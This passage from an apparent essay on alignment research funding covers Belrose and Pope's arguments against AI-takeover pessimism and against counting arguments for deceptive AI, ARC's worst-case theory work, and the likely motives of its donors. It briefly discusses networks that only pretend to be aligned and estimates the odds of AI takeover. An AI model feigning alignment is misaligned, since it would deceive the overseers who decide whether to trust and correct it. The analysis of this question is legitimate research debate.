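Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, are much more optimistic than Christiano. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. Christiano put the chance of a takeover at 22% that same year. Belrose and Pope pointed out that developers can read and change every number in a neural network. Gradient descent adjusts all those numbers according to how they affect the result. Parents and teachers have no such access to a child's brain, yet most children grow up to share many of their society's values.

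Belrose and Pope also criticized a common argument for expecting deceptive AI. The argument is that training will probably produce a network that only pretends to be aligned, because many more possible networks would pretend than would really be aligned. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they replied that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that networks will memorize their training data and fail on anything new, because far more possible networks do that than generalize well, as real networks do.

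Pope had made a related objection to treating alignment like computer security. Security engineers assume that clever attackers will look for any weakness, but he argued that a training method faces no such attacker unless it has already produced one.

Neither argument was aimed at ARC, and ARC could accept the one about counting. A worst-case researcher can reject a training method because it might produce the human simulator, even if the human simulator is unlikely and doesn't outnumber the direct translator. But both arguments bear on whether the worst case deserves so much attention. Suppose a backup plan has a 10% chance of working when existing methods fail. If existing methods fail 25% of the time, the plan prevents a failure in 2.5% of all cases. If they fail 1% of the time, it prevents a failure in only 0.1% of cases, and the same researchers might do more good elsewhere.

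The research these two chose only partly fits the idea that optimists neglect theory. Belrose, a very confident optimist, led interpretability work at EleutherAI and helped develop its quirky models, which were used to study ARC's own problem. The team tested how well probes worked on models they could train, but did not attempt a worst-case guarantee. Pope worked with the alignment researcher Alex Turner on shard theory, an account of how rewards gradually shape a learner's values. Shard theory is also theoretical, but it concerns what learning tends to produce rather than the worst case.

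For these two, the divide was more between likely and worst cases than between experiments and theory. Two people may not be typical, even of those who share their confidence.

### The theory, the founder or the evaluations

Even a donor known to be optimistic about alignment might have had no particular interest in worst-case theory. In 2022, donating to ARC also meant backing Christiano, who had helped invent the standard method of training language models from human ratings. A donor could have thought he would find something useful whatever he worked on. Later donors could have wanted to fund ARC's evaluations.

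The timing of the grants narrows the explanations a little. Open Philanthropy made its first grant when ARC had almost nothing to show except theory, so evaluations were probably not the reason. But ARC then had only two people, one of whom was Christiano, so supporting the theory also meant supporting him. By the time of the second grant, and of Tallinn's first, all three explanations were possible. The purpose is obvious only for the 2023 grant that was restricted to evaluations.

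Christiano and the evaluations team left ARC within about a month of each other in the spring of 2024, so if donations fell after that, either departure could be the reason. Tallinn's fund, however, recommended almost equal amounts for ARC and METR that year, which suggests that its assessors saw some value in the theory by itself. ARC's amount was small compared with his earlier grants, but ARC needed much less money once it had stopped paying for evaluations.

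Christiano's return is a cleaner comparison because the evaluations team stayed at METR. If ARC's old donors come back with much larger gifts, he is probably part of the reason. But AI's rapid progress in 2026 could also have made them more willing to fund any kind of backup plan.

ARC's funders have also supported other theorists. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC, became a second funder in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. The list assigns about $1.8 million of his money to four projects on the foundations of agency or formal verification, including $1 million for a group called Dovetail. Tallinn contributed $130,000 to the same four. Neither Christiano's presence nor ARC's evaluations can explain this support. However, most of this work is closer to MIRI's older program than to ARC's, and it was again the fund's assessors who recommended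 it.

Better evidence probably exists but isn't public. The assessors' scores and notes would show which part of ARC's work they valued, and Open Philanthropy's internal reasoning for its grants might show whether anyone compared ELK with experimental projects. Donors could also say whether they would have given Christiano the same money to run experiments.
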